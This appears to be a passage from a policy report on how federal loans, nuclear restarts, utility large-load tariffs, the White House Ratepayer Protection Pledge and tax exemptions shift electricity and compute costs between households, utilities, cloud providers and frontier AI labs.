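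After the loans closed, Associate Deputy Energy Secretary Alex Fitzsimmons told Utility Dive at an industry conference that Georgia Power and Alabama Power were still setting up arrangements to pass on the savings. In the same interview, he said the companies were returning the benefits directly to ratepayers. He also emphasized the role of state commissions, which regulate what utilities may earn.

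The duty may not apply to every borrower, because it covers only electric utilities. Georgia Power clearly is one, but it is arguable whether Constellation is, since it will sell Crane's power to Microsoft under a long-term contract. If Constellation does count, the customer entitled to the benefit might be Microsoft. A rule that protects households when the borrower is a local utility could then require Constellation to give Microsoft a discount.

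Congress must reauthorize section 1706 for the program to continue. The think tank Third Way proposes doing so in 2027, before the program expires, and stating its purpose more clearly. Congress could also use the reauthorization to define which customers should benefit.

### The $26.5 billion package for Georgia and Alabama

The package consists of about $22.4 billion for Georgia Power and $4.1 billion for Alabama Power. Because the loans cover at most 80% of eligible costs, the utilities would have to spend at least $33 billion on eligible projects to draw the full amount.

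The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Lowering Electricity Costs in Georgia and Alabama* (2026) lists more than 200 projects, in which the utilities will add or upgrade 16.7 gigawatts of generating capacity. That total includes 5.3 gigawatts of new gas plants, about half a gigawatt of gas upgrades and 1 gigawatt of modernized hydropower. The Washington Examiner also reports 3.5 gigawatts of batteries. Another 6.3 gigawatts come from license renewals and upgrades at nuclear plants, and most of that capacity already exists. At Vogtle's two older reactors, for example, the planned upgrade raises output by only 3.4%. The money also pays for about 1,300 miles of transmission lines and other grid projects.

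In 2025 Georgia's regulators approved almost 10 gigawatts of new generation and storage, almost all of it for data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The loans will finance some of this capacity.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) estimates that the loans will reduce Southern's interest expenses by more than $300 million a year once the utilities have received all the money. That is a saving of about 1.1 percentage points on $26.54 billion. Since Georgia Power's first draw carried an interest rate of 5.041%, the estimate implies that private lenders would have charged roughly 6.2%. The announcement does not include the private rate used for comparison. An earlier $15 billion guarantee for the California utility PG&E would have saved more than $100 million a year, or at least 0.7 points, so the Southern estimate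 is on the high side but not implausible.

An equal split of $300 million a year among the two utilities' 4.3 million customers would come to about $70 each. The actual shares would be much less even, because a data center can use as much electricity as a city.

The Department puts total savings over the life of the loans at $7.3 billion, less than the $9 billion that $300 million a year would produce over 30 years. The annual figure applies only while the whole amount is outstanding. Southern Company can draw the money in stages until September 15, 2033 (Southern Company, 2026), and it saves nothing on money it has not borrowed. Repaying principal before the end of the term also reduces the savings. The table shows the effect of both, assuming the 30 years run from February 2026 and the interest advantage stays at 1.1 percentage points.

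| How the utilities draw and repay the money | Equivalent years at the full balance | Total interest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full amount drawn at once, all repaid after 30 years | 30 | $9.0 billion |
| Drawn evenly until September 2033, all repaid at the end | About 26 | About $7.9 billion |
| Drawn evenly until September 2033, then repaid in equal yearly amounts | 15 | About $4.5 billion |

The Department's estimate of $7.3 billion in savings equals about 24 years of savings at the full balance, which is consistent with the utilities drawing the loans gradually and repaying most of the principal late. Georgia Power's older federal loans are partly repaid before they mature in 2044, according to an earlier filing by Southern Company. Southern warns that the actual savings will depend on how much it borrows, when, and how far federal rates are below private ones at each draw.

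Most of the $7.3 billion in savings would also come many years from now. If the Department added up the yearly savings without discounting them, as seems likely from these figures, the total overstates what the loans are worth today. Even a full $300 million a year for 30 years has a present value of about $4.6 billion at a 5% discount rate.

The Department announced the savings when they had hardly begun. Georgia Power had drawn $1 billion by the end of March, and an advantage of 1.1 percentage points on that amount saves about $11 million a year. In July 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) counted $30 billion in utility loans as "deployed", which must include the full Southern package, even any part the utilities had not yet drawn.

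In its fact sheet, the Department promises "real and immediate" savings and points to rate freezes in both states, but those freezes predate the loans. Georgia's regulators froze Georgia Power's base rates in 2025 until at least the end of 2028, and Alabama Power's rates are frozen through 2027, as Utility Dive reported. During a freeze, cheaper debt does not automatically lower base rates. It improves the utility's finances or offsets other costs, unless the company credits the savings to customers separately or the commission orders it to. Without such a credit or order, interest savings could reach Georgia customers' base rates in 2029 at the earliest, three years after the loan closed.

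By then the loan savings may be hard to separate from other promised reductions. Georgia Power has said the typical family will save $180 a year from 2029, up from the $102 it promised earlier, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County*. The company says this saving comes from what large data centers pay. If it also counts its cheaper federal debt toward the same $180, households get nothing extra from the loan. The state commission could prevent this by requiring Georgia Power to report the interest saved on each draw.

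Southern's shareholders may also gain. The company plans to spend $81 billion between 2026 and 2030 and needs to protect its credit rating while doing so. Power Magazine notes that lower interest payments would improve the ratio of cash to debt that credit agencies use to judge the company. Cheap federal credit therefore makes a large building program easier to finance, even before customers' bills change.

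Critics worry that households could face higher bills for plants they do not need if the data centers do not arrive. Cheaper financing would only partly offset the increase. The Georgia Public Service Commission responds that Georgia Power has agreed to backstop the new projects financially from 2029 to 2031. The backstop protects customers in the years when many data centers are due to open, but the loans run for more than two decades after it ends.

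### Other utility loans and the nuclear supply chain

The table lists the Southern loans alongside other large utility loans and a commitment for nuclear equipment. A closed loan binds both sides, but under a conditional commitment the borrower still has terms to meet.

| Borrower or purpose | Amount | What it finances | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | Power plants, batteries and grid projects | Closed, February 2026 |
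| A unit of American Electric Power (AEP) | $1.6 billion | About 5,000 miles of transmission lines in five states | Closed, October 2025 |
| DTE Gas | $1.6 billion | About 800 miles of gas mains and service lines in Michigan | Existing loan by July 2026 |
| PG&E | $15 billion | Utility projects in California | Closed, January 2025; its future was soon in doubt |
| Nuclear supply chain | $17.5 billion | Parts with long delivery times for 10 large reactors | Conditional commitment, announced June 2026 |

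AEP matters to OpenAI because AEP's network will carry most of the Pike County campus's first power. The Department's loan covers lines in Ohio and four other states, but the loan description does not connect any of them to the campus. OpenAI might benefit from a stronger network even if the campus uses none of the rebuilt lines.

The $17.5 billion for reactor parts is less directly connected to any lab, because no lab can use the reactors' power until a company has built them and sold their output. The Department expects the money to speed up 10 large reactors, with a total capacity of more than 11 gigawatts, by as much as three years. It is also lending billions of dollars for upgrades at operating nuclear plants, according to Business Standard's *US to revive 3 shuttered nuclear plants to meet rising electricity demand*.

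A government has the most bargaining power to add conditions before it closes a loan. The Southern package shows how much can change at that stage. The former loan official told Latitude Media that it began under the Biden administration as an application for about $20 billion, with solar projects and a heavy emphasis on transmission. Southern asked the loan office to pause the deal after the 2024 election. The version that closed under President Trump had no solar and included 5 gigawatts of new gas plants.

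The Trump administration has also reopened older deals. The loan office said it was canceling $29.9 billion of inherited loans and conditional commitments, including almost $5 billion for the Grain Belt Express transmission line. Federal courts are now considering whether such cancellations of earlier energy funding are legal. Their rulings will help show how far the government can depart from a deal it has already made, which affects any condition a later administration might want to impose on existing borrowers.

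### Three nuclear restarts

The Department is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart the Palisades, Crane and Duane Arnold plants. All three closed before their licenses expired, largely because their electricity cost too much to compete. Demand from data centers has since raised the price buyers will pay.

| | Palisades, Michigan | Crane, Pennsylvania | Duane Arnold, Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holtec | Constellation | NextEra Energy |
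| Capacity | 800 megawatts | 835 megawatts | 615 megawatts |
| Closed | 2022 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Federal loan | Up to $1.52 billion | $1 billion | Up to $1.9 billion |
| Loan as a share of restart cost | Unclear | About 63% of $1.6 billion | Unclear |
| Main buyer | Rural electric cooperatives | Microsoft, for 20 years | Google, for 25 years |
| Expected restart | Contracts require service by March 2027 | 2027 | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
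| Route to a frontier lab | None known | Through Microsoft's cloud | Through Google, Google DeepMind's parent |

Duane Arnold has the shortest route from a federal loan to a frontier lab. NextEra will sell most of the plant's output to Google and 50 megawatts to the Central Iowa Power Cooperative, according to The Next Web's *US closes $1.9bn loan to restart the Iowa nuclear plant powering Google*. That leaves Google about 92% of the output. The power is meant for Google's cloud and AI infrastructure in Iowa, and the company is considering up to six data centers near the plant. Google DeepMind belongs to the same corporate group, so only one contract separates the federal borrower from a frontier lab's owner. Google's Iowa data centers may also serve search, advertising and outside cloud customers, and NextEra's contract does not show that DeepMind will train a particular model there.

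Constellation announced the Crane restart in 2024 together with its Microsoft agreement. A lab that rents computing power from Microsoft, as OpenAI long has, is linked to Constellation through two contracts, its own with Microsoft and Microsoft's with Constellation. Microsoft could use the electricity contract to support its data centers across the region without assigning the power to any one customer. The plant will feed the regional grid rather than a dedicated line, so only contracts and payments will connect the reactor to a lab.

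Palisades has no known connection to a frontier lab. Holtec announced in 2023 that two rural electric cooperatives, Wolverine Power Cooperative and Hoosier Energy, would buy the plant's output. They supply local cooperatives that sell power to homes and businesses, which could include a data center. On present evidence, though, Palisades has the least to do with frontier AI of the three restarts.

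Palisades is the restart closest to running. The Biden administration approved its loan in 2024, Michigan added state money, and the Trump administration continued the federal payments. Holtec began loading fuel in August 2026. In mid-October, Business Standard reported that the company had paused the work to find out why a fuel assembly had tilted.

Constellation still hopes to restart Crane in 2027. Duane Arnold needs three licensing changes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covering its operating conditions, emergency plan and security plan. The regulator said in April 2026 that it would issue them before January 2028. In August it published a draft assessment that found no significant environmental impact.

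The timing suggests that the federal loans did not persuade Microsoft and Google to sign. Constellation signed its contract with Microsoft more than a year before the Department closed the Crane loan in November 2025. NextEra and Google announced theirs in October 2025, 11 months before the Duane Arnold loan. Constellation and NextEra keep the interest savings unless those contracts tie the price of power to the owner's financing costs. However, the owners may have expected federal help when they negotiated, in which case the price could already reflect some of its value.

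The saving is small compared with the value of the electricity. If Constellation got the same 1.1-point advantage as Southern, a $1 billion loan would save it about $11 million a year. That is less than $2 per megawatt-hour if the reactor produces 90% of its maximum output. Constellation's actual advantage may differ because its credit and its alternatives differ from Southern's.

### The Department's case and the objections

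The Department argues that the restarts will supply electricity, create jobs and help the country compete in AI. When it closed the Crane loan, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant would help the country expand manufacturing and "win the AI race" (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes Loan to Restart Nuclear Power Plant in Pennsylvania*, 2025). At Duane Arnold, the Department expects nearly 1,500 construction jobs and more than 450 jobs once the plant runs (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Closes $1.9 Billion Loan to Restart Duane Arnold Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

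Restarting a reactor is also faster and cheaper than building a large new one, University of Michigan nuclear engineer Todd Allen told Business Standard. But a Utility Dive analysis cited by The Next Web found only one or two other candidates for restart in the country, and these are in a worse position because they have been closed longer.

Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the loans are unnecessary because private investors should pay for low-risk projects in a market with enormous demand. The timing of the contracts supports his argument, at least for Crane and Duane Arnold. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, calls Duane Arnold a "perfect example of data centres paying their own way", and NextEra and Google say that Google's agreement covers the cost of producing its power. If so, the case for a federal loan is weaker. Jennifer Gordon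 of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, replies that federal financing is a good way to get electricity the country needs. Her argument is strongest where a loan speeds up a restart, but neither owner has publicly shown that it does.

It is also uncertain whether the loans for these plants will lower electricity bills. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly said Duane Arnold's output would reduce electricity costs but did not explain how. The Department declined to tell Utility Dive how the loan fits with the administration's pledge to protect households from the costs of data centers. More generation can lower prices across a region, but for the loan to help Iowa households, the plant has to add more power than is used by any new data centers it leads Google to build.

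Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, objects on safety grounds. Engineers designed most American reactors to withstand the natural disasters of the 1970s and 1980s, and climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. A storm damaged Duane Arnold in August 2020, two months before its planned closure. Lyman accepts that the owners could make the plants safe by setting the right standard and spending enough to meet it, but he says they are not doing so. He says taxpayers' money should go toward reducing those risks.

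The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approvals are the main check on that concern, but they do not remove the financial risk of a restart. No commercial reactor is known to have resumed generating electricity after its owner began decommissioning it, and Palisades will be the first test. If the fuel problem delays it past March 2027, its buyers may gain the right to renegotiate or leave their contracts, and Holtec would have to repay a federal loan with less certain income.

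## Power contracts and rates for very large customers

A federal loan can lower a utility's interest costs, but state regulators decide how customers share the cost of the plants and lines the utility builds. If a data center pays less than it costs to serve, households and other businesses make up the difference through their electricity bills, which subsidizes the data center even without a tax break or grant.

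### How costs move between customers

A regulated utility usually has a monopoly on delivering power in its territory. Its rates cover its running costs and repay its investments over decades, with a profit for shareholders. The state commission can refuse to let the utility recover money it spent imprudently. Logan Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group, calls such a refusal "wildly unusual" in WWNO's *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026). Once the commission accepts an investment as prudent, customers have to pay for it even if the company that needed it has left.

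A data center can shift costs to other customers in several ways. The commission may spread the cost of a new transmission line across all customers, even if the utility built it mainly for one site. The utility may offer the data center a discounted special contract to win its business. The data center may also close or use less power than it promised, leaving the utility with a plant that is only partly used.

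Suppose a utility builds a power plant and a power line for one data center. The plant costs $80 million a year and the line costs $20 million a year, and both costs stay level for 30 years. The utility has a million other customers.

| What happens | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Effect on each other customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data center pays the full cost | $100 million | Nothing | None |
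| All customers share the line's cost by electricity use, and the data center uses 30% | $86 million | $14 million | $14 more |
| The data center has a 10% discount | $90 million | $10 million | $10 more |
| The data center leaves, and the utility sells the plant's output for $50 million | Nothing | $50 million | $50 more |
| The data center pays 10% above cost | $110 million | $10 million less than before | $10 less |

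If the data center leaves after 15 years, the other customers pay $750 million over the remaining 15. The last row shows the outcome utilities promise.

### Minimum bills, collateral and exit fees

Utilities and commissions try to prevent cost shifts with large-load tariffs, as AEP Ohio does, or with individually negotiated contracts, as Southern Company's utilities do.

AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023. Data centers there were using about 600 megawatts by 2024, and the company expected 5 gigawatts by 2030, but it had received inquiries for more than 30 gigawatts, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. If the company had built for all of those inquiries, other customers could have had to pay for lines that nobody used. The state's utility commission approved a tariff in July 2025 to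 protect them (PUCO, 2025), and AEP Ohio then began connecting new data centers again.

The table compares the tariff summarized in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* with the contract terms that Southern's chief financial officer, David Poroch, described to analysts, as reported by Power Magazine.

| Term | AEP Ohio's tariff | Southern's negotiated contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 4 years of growing use, then 8 years | At least 15 years for data centers |
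| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of the contracted capacity | At least 100% of the yearly cost the customer adds |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, unless the customer has strong credit and ample cash | "Significant" collateral tied to the termination payment |
| Leaving early | Three years of minimum charges, and only after five years at full capacity | A payment tied to the cost of service over the rest of the contract |

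Under the Ohio tariff, a data center that reserves 1,000 megawatts pays for at least 850, even if it uses only 300. A 50-megawatt site pays for at least 36, because the tariff sets a lower minimum share for smaller customers. A customer that cancels before the site has power, or delays by more than a year, reimburses AEP Ohio for everything the utility spent on the connection.

A customer saves little or nothing by leaving early because it must pay an exit fee. A data center with a four-year ramp-up has a 12-year contract and can leave after year nine at the earliest. It then owes three years of minimum charges, which is what it would have paid by staying to the end and using very little power.

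Ohio's minimum bill mainly protects customers from paying for underused wires. Data centers there can buy electricity from competing suppliers, so AEP Ohio does not build power plants for them. But a data center could switch to the default supply that AEP Ohio buys for customers who have not chosen a supplier. Under interim rules the commission adopted in August 2026, a data center must give 180 days' notice to switch, and AEP Ohio buys its power separately and charges the data center for running that purchase (AEP Ohio tariff book, 2026).

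In Georgia and Alabama, by contrast, Southern's utilities build the power plants as well as the wires, so more money is at risk if a customer leaves. In January 2025, Georgia's commission adopted a rule for new customers above 100 megawatts. The rule lets Georgia Power charge them for power plants and distant grid upgrades as well as on-site equipment, and raises the maximum contract length from 5 years to 15. By February 2026, Southern had signed 26 large contracts totaling 10 gigawatts.

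Southern's termination payment covers only the rest of the contract, but a gas plant can run for decades after a 15-year contract ends. From then on, households and other customers are protected only if the data center renews, another buyer wants the power, or payments under the contract have already covered most of the plant's cost.

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a Meta affiliate opposed the Ohio terms and backed a rival settlement. The Data Center Coalition, their trade group, argued that a utility should not single out one industry. That objection has some force, since a large factory can also close and leave a power line unused. But few factories ask for hundreds of megawatts at once, and the tariff exempts data centers below 25 megawatts.

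### Meta's Louisiana campus and the Cottonwood plant

In August 2025 the Louisiana Public Service Commission approved three gas plants that Entergy Louisiana is building for Hyperion, Meta's $50 billion data center in Richland Parish. In March 2026 Entergy applied to spend another $21.37 billion on the data center's expansion. The application includes seven more gas plants and rests on a 20-year contract with Evest, LLC, a Meta subsidiary, according to WWNO's *Entergy wants to fast-track $21B Meta deal* (2026).

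Entergy says Meta is paying for the plants. Biz New Orleans' *Data Center Boom Raises New Pollution Concerns* reports that Entergy's agreements with Meta include advance payments, minimum monthly bills and financial guarantees. These protections resemble those in Georgia and Ohio, but their possible gaps are already visible in the first three plants.

One of them, Waterford 5, will now cost $1.755 billion, 63% more than Entergy first estimated. Savings elsewhere have limited the whole project's increase to about 10%, bringing its total to $4.36 billion. Entergy told Meta about the higher cost in January 2026, and Meta told it to keep building. According to Burke, Meta has agreed to pay more during its 15-year contract, but other customers could have to pay some of the extra cost afterward. The commission declined to cap what Entergy can spend.

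By a rough calculation, customers would still owe about $2 billion on the three plants when that contract ends after 15 years. This assumes that Entergy spreads the plants' cost of about $4 billion evenly over a 30-year life. Customers would lose the full $2 billion only if the plants had become worthless, and Meta's contract may pay off the plants faster. The seven new plants would cost $12.9 billion, and under the same assumption customers would still owe $4.3 billion after 20 years.

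Commissioner Davante Lewis, who voted against the first deal, considers the second riskier. Some of Entergy's plants were already aging when the commission approved the first three new ones, so other customers could have used the new plants if Meta left. He says those customers have no similar need for the seven plants in the second deal.

Under Entergy's application, other customers also pay for at least $470 million of grid infrastructure, including a 58-mile transmission line. Meta pays for other lines and substations.

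The dispute over the Cottonwood plant shows how costs can shift to other customers outside a data center's contract. Entergy planned to buy the 1.26-gigawatt gas plant in East Texas for $1.8 billion and said it needed the power for growth unrelated to data centers. If the commission had accepted that, all customers would have paid for the plant through their rates. The purchase would have added about $9 to the average monthly household bill, according to SAN's *Louisiana utility's plan to buy Texas power plant derailed over ratepayer cost*, or $8 according to KPEL's *Landry Adds Data Center Tax Break Conditions for Future Louisiana Deals*.

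Testimony prepared for the commission gave a different reason for Entergy's need for the plant, attributing the near-term shortage primarily to the size and timing of the "extraordinary Meta-Related Load Additions". Entergy and Meta both dispute this. Governor Jeff Landry, a supporter of data centers, urged the commission in June not to let anyone take advantage of power markets at ratepayers' expense. *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that by late July an analyst considered the deal "increasingly in doubt". Entergy has since put the purchase on hold indefinitely but may return with revised terms.

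Cottonwood would have shifted costs to other customers even if Meta had paid everything its contract required, because a minimum bill covers only the costs that the utility and the commission assign to that customer. When a utility adds thousands of megawatts for one company and buys other plants in the same years, the commission has to decide which plants serve which customers, and it needs good information about the company's demand to do so.

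Louisiana's commission declined to make Meta disclose some of that information. Advocacy groups had subpoenaed Meta for evidence of its power needs and the jobs it would create, and an administrative law judge recommended that the company comply. The commissioners rejected her recommendation three to one in August, according to WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026). The day before the vote, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Tracked changes* that an Entergy executive ghostwrote commission motions supporting Meta and Hyundai.

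The commission is also reviewing the seven new plants under faster rules, which exempt Entergy from testing the market for a cheaper option. Three groups sued in November, arguing that the commission adopted those rules without telling the public what was changing. They have asked a judge to stop the December 16 vote on the plants (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

### Whether large customers lower other people's bills

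Utilities argue that data centers can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Much of a utility's spending on wires, plants and staff stays the same when it sells more power. If a new customer pays more than the extra cost of serving it, the surplus helps pay for the existing system.

Georgia Power puts that surplus at about $1.7 billion or more from 2029 to 2031. Entergy expects its expanded agreement with Meta to bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits over two decades, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*. That averages roughly $130 million a year. Both figures are the utilities' own forecasts and depend on construction costs, fuel prices and how much power the data centers use. The $676 million overrun at Waterford 5 equals about five years of Entergy's projected benefits, though Meta will pay at least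 part of the overrun.

Critics point to costs that a contract with one customer may not cover. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group critical of fossil fuels, argues in *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) that ten new gas plants will make the region more dependent on gas and could push up its price. Even if Meta pays for all the fuel its own plants burn, households will pay more if gas becomes more expensive. The group also warns that customers would be liable for unneeded plants if demand for AI falls short. These arguments don't fully support its conclusion that data centers "are not paying their own way," because they describe risks and do not measure what households have paid so far.

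The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in April 2026 that data center growth could account for $14 billion to $26 billion of wholesale electricity costs in Louisiana through 2041. The estimate does not specify how much of that cost data centers would pay themselves, so it does not contradict Entergy's forecast.

In Ohio, the criticism came from industrial customers. An expert for the state's manufacturers testified that AEP Ohio's tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers", according to Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association's energy group had backed the technology companies' rival settlement, and the commission rejected the expert's view. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, took the opposite side, saying in *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) that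 the tariff reduces the financial risk for households.

The evidence supports a limited version of the utilities' argument. A data center that pays more than it costs to serve can lower other customers' bills, especially where the grid has spare capacity. The argument is weaker in Louisiana, where Entergy has to build new plants at rising prices. In every state, other customers benefit only if the commission uses the surplus to lower rates, much as they rely on it to pass on the savings from federal loans.

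### Who signs, and how the lab pays

A frontier lab may be the utility's customer or may be two contracts away from it.

| Project | Who signs with the utility | How the model developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | Georgia Power bills OpenAI |
| Southern's other large contracts | Google, Meta, Microsoft and the developer Compass Datacenters | Google and Meta pay directly; labs renting from Microsoft or Compass pay through cloud prices, rent or power charges |
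| Pike County, Ohio | Probably SB Energy, as the campus operator | OpenAI's affiliate makes power payments alongside its rent |
| Richland Parish, Louisiana (expansion) | Evest, a Meta subsidiary | The cost stays within Meta |

AEP Ohio will study a request for electricity only if the customer owns or leases the site or has an option on it. A developer or a lab with a lease can meet this condition, but a lab that only buys computing power cannot. However, the collateral rule can bring another company into the contract, because a developer with weak credit can rely on a financial sponsor's credit rating and cash if the sponsor also signs. A lab or its backer could be that sponsor.

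The companies have not published the terms that determine whether OpenAI's affiliate in Pike County also owes SB Energy the minimum charges for power it does not use. A cloud provider can instead include electricity in the price of computing. If that price is fixed, the provider bears any unexpected increase in electricity costs until the contract is up for renewal.

The utility's terms affect the lab in all these arrangements, even if the lab has not signed them, because the utility controls the supply. AEP Ohio requires its own meter at every large data center and records the highest half-hour of use each month. If a site exceeds its contracted capacity by more than one megawatt, the company can suspend service with the commission's approval. A neocloud whose customers run too many chips at once could lose power to the whole building, so it has a strong reason to limit their use.

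Texas has gone further with a 2025 law that requires new customers above 75 megawatts to have equipment that allows them to be disconnected from the grid remotely in an emergency. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott halted new data center connections to the state's grid pending state audits. A government that can delay or cut off a data center's electricity has influence over every company in it, including a lab the government has never dealt with.

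This works well for conditions on electricity because the meter measures what the contract limits. A meter cannot show which model a lab is training or whether the lab has tested it, so conditions on training or testing would need other evidence.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

On March 4, 2026, seven companies signed a pledge at the White House to protect households from the cost of powering data centers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic.

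The companies promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades the centers need. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, they also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and infrastructure even if they do not use it. That last promise resembles the minimum bills in Ohio and Georgia.

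The pledge is voluntary, according to w.media's *American tech giants sign pledge to protect households from power price escalation* (2026), and non-regulatory, according to Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. At the signing, a speaker said the companies were making themselves "accountable to you, Mr. President, and to the American people", according to The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). This accountability is political and gives a household with a higher bill no obvious way to make a company pay. The promises become enforceable when a utility writes them into a service contract or a commission includes them in a tariff.

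Developers and neoclouds are also missing from the list, although they often sign the utility contract. OpenAI's promise does not bind SB Energy, so to keep that promise in Ohio, OpenAI would have to pay SB Energy enough to cover the full cost. Anthropic's landlords and cloud providers have made no such promise unless they are among the seven signers, as Google is.

Louisiana is an early test of the pledge Meta signed in March to cover the cost of delivering power to its data centers. Other Entergy customers are still responsible for the 58-mile transmission line, now estimated at $363.5 million. The commission approved the line before Meta signed, so Meta could argue that the pledge applies only to later projects. Meta could also offer to pay for the line, whose estimated cost is less than 1% of the campus's $50 billion price.

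## How much of the benefit reaches the lab

A tax exemption, a cheap loan or a low electricity rate first helps the company that buys the servers, borrows the money or pays the power bill. Economists use *economic incidence* to mean who ends up better off, which can differ from who receives the support on paper. When Texas exempts CoreWeave's servers from sales tax, CoreWeave can keep the saving as profit or charge OpenAI less. Nvidia may also take part of the saving by charging more for chips that its customers can buy tax-free. It may do this even where a lab holds the exemption itself, as Anthropic does at three Texas sites.

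### Scarcity and the split between buyer and seller

In a competitive market, the split depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices. Supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase what they offer when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change what they purchase, and it is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value. For a subsidy paid to the seller:

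**Buyer's share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute value of demand elasticity)**

Suppose the government pays cloud providers a subsidy of *s* for each hour of computing, and the price falls by *d*. Providers then receive *s* − *d* more per hour. They offer more hours in proportion to supply elasticity × (*s* − *d*), and labs buy more in proportion to demand elasticity × *d*. The price settles where the two increases match, so *d* = *s* × supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity). The more capacity providers add in response to the subsidy, the further they have to cut the price to sell it, and the more the lab gains.

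The table assumes a demand elasticity of 1 in absolute value. The supply elasticities are illustrative, not estimates.

| Market for computing | Supply elasticity | Lab's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce: providers can add little capacity | 0.2 | 17% | 83% |
| In between | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Plentiful: providers can easily add capacity | 5 | 83% | 17% |

The market was close to the case in the first row at the start of 2026. CoreWeave said on its *CRWV Q4 2025 Earnings Call* that it had allocated nearly all of its new capacity for 2026. It also said that average prices for Nvidia's older A100 chips had risen during 2025, and that the average price of the newer H100 was within 10% of its level at the start of that year. A provider that has sold everything it can build cannot respond to a tax break by offering more hours until it gets more chips and power, and until then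 it has no reason to lower its price.

A low demand elasticity, by contrast, raises the lab's share in the formula. A lab has one if it would buy almost the same amount of computing at any price. If the supply and demand elasticities were both 0.2, the lab would get half the benefit. But when capacity is completely fixed, the lab's share is zero however much it wants to buy.

In a glut of chips, the type of subsidy affects how quickly the lab benefits. Providers with idle chips compete on price and may charge little more than their running costs, so cheaper electricity would soon lower the lab's price. A sales tax exemption on new servers lowers prices only once providers start expanding again, because a provider with idle chips has little reason to buy more.

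Location also affects the split, because a lab can train a model in almost any state. The accounting firm EY calculated that the effective tax rate on data centers at the end of 2025 was 1.2% in Ohio and 16.9% in California, according to *States That Gave Data Centers Billions in Tax Breaks*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. A lab has little reason to pay a California provider much more for the same computing, so Ohio providers can keep much of the tax difference unless competition for sites forces them to pay it to landowners. One state's exemption probably does little to lower the national price, but the exemptions of more than 35 states together could lower it noticeably, and widespread repeal would hurt labs more than repeal in Ohio alone.

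The saving can also shrink at each contract between the recipient and the lab. If the developers at Abilene passed on half of their property tax saving to Oracle, and Oracle passed on half of that to OpenAI, OpenAI would receive a quarter of the original saving.

The formula assumes many buyers and sellers, none of which can set the price. Large AI contracts are negotiated between a few companies, so bargaining power also affects the price. OpenAI, with its multibillion-dollar contracts, can demand a lower price from CoreWeave than a small customer can, though CoreWeave can resist if another lab wants the same chips.

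### Tax terms in leases and cloud contracts

The lease or cloud contract determines who gains first, however the market would divide the benefit in the long run. Under a triple-net lease, such as those in Milam County, a tax abatement directly lowers the tenant's costs. Under a gross lease, the landlord pays the tax out of a fixed rent and keeps the saving.

Even with a triple-net lease, a landlord that expects an abatement when it sets the rent can capture part of it by charging more rent. If an abatement cuts the tenant's annual tax bill from $10 million to $5 million, but the landlord has set the annual rent $2 million higher because of it, the tenant keeps $3 million of the $5 million saving, or 60%. In Milam County, OpenAI would recover a little of the landlord's part through its shares and warrants in SB Energy.

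Under its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave probably keeps the saving from a sales tax exemption on the servers it buys, and pays the extra cost if a state repeals the exemption, unless the order form sets other terms. The agreement requires Meta to pay any sales tax and similar taxes on its purchase of CoreWeave's services, which CoreWeave's prices exclude. CoreWeave pays tax on its own net income. The clause does not mention sales tax on CoreWeave's own server purchases.

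A neocloud that wins tax relief after agreeing to a fixed price can keep the saving until the contract ends. That can take years, since most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from multi-year contracts under which customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it. In Texas, a neocloud could even get relief on servers it has already bought, because companies that register late can claim refunds. But if it expects the relief when it bids, competition may force it to offer a lower price.

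Under CoreWeave's May 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, if OpenAI asks for an additional feature, its fee rises by CoreWeave's cost plus a margin, which CoreWeave calculates in a similar way to its fees for other services. A tax exemption that lowers the cost of new equipment for that feature should therefore lower OpenAI's fee. If the margin is a percentage of cost, the fee falls by more than the tax saved. With a 25% margin, for example, a $100 tax saving cuts the fee by $125. But this clause covers only additions. The main prices are in order forms that the agreement treats as confidential, so a state that exempts CoreWeave's servers from tax cannot tell from the published contract whether OpenAI pays less.

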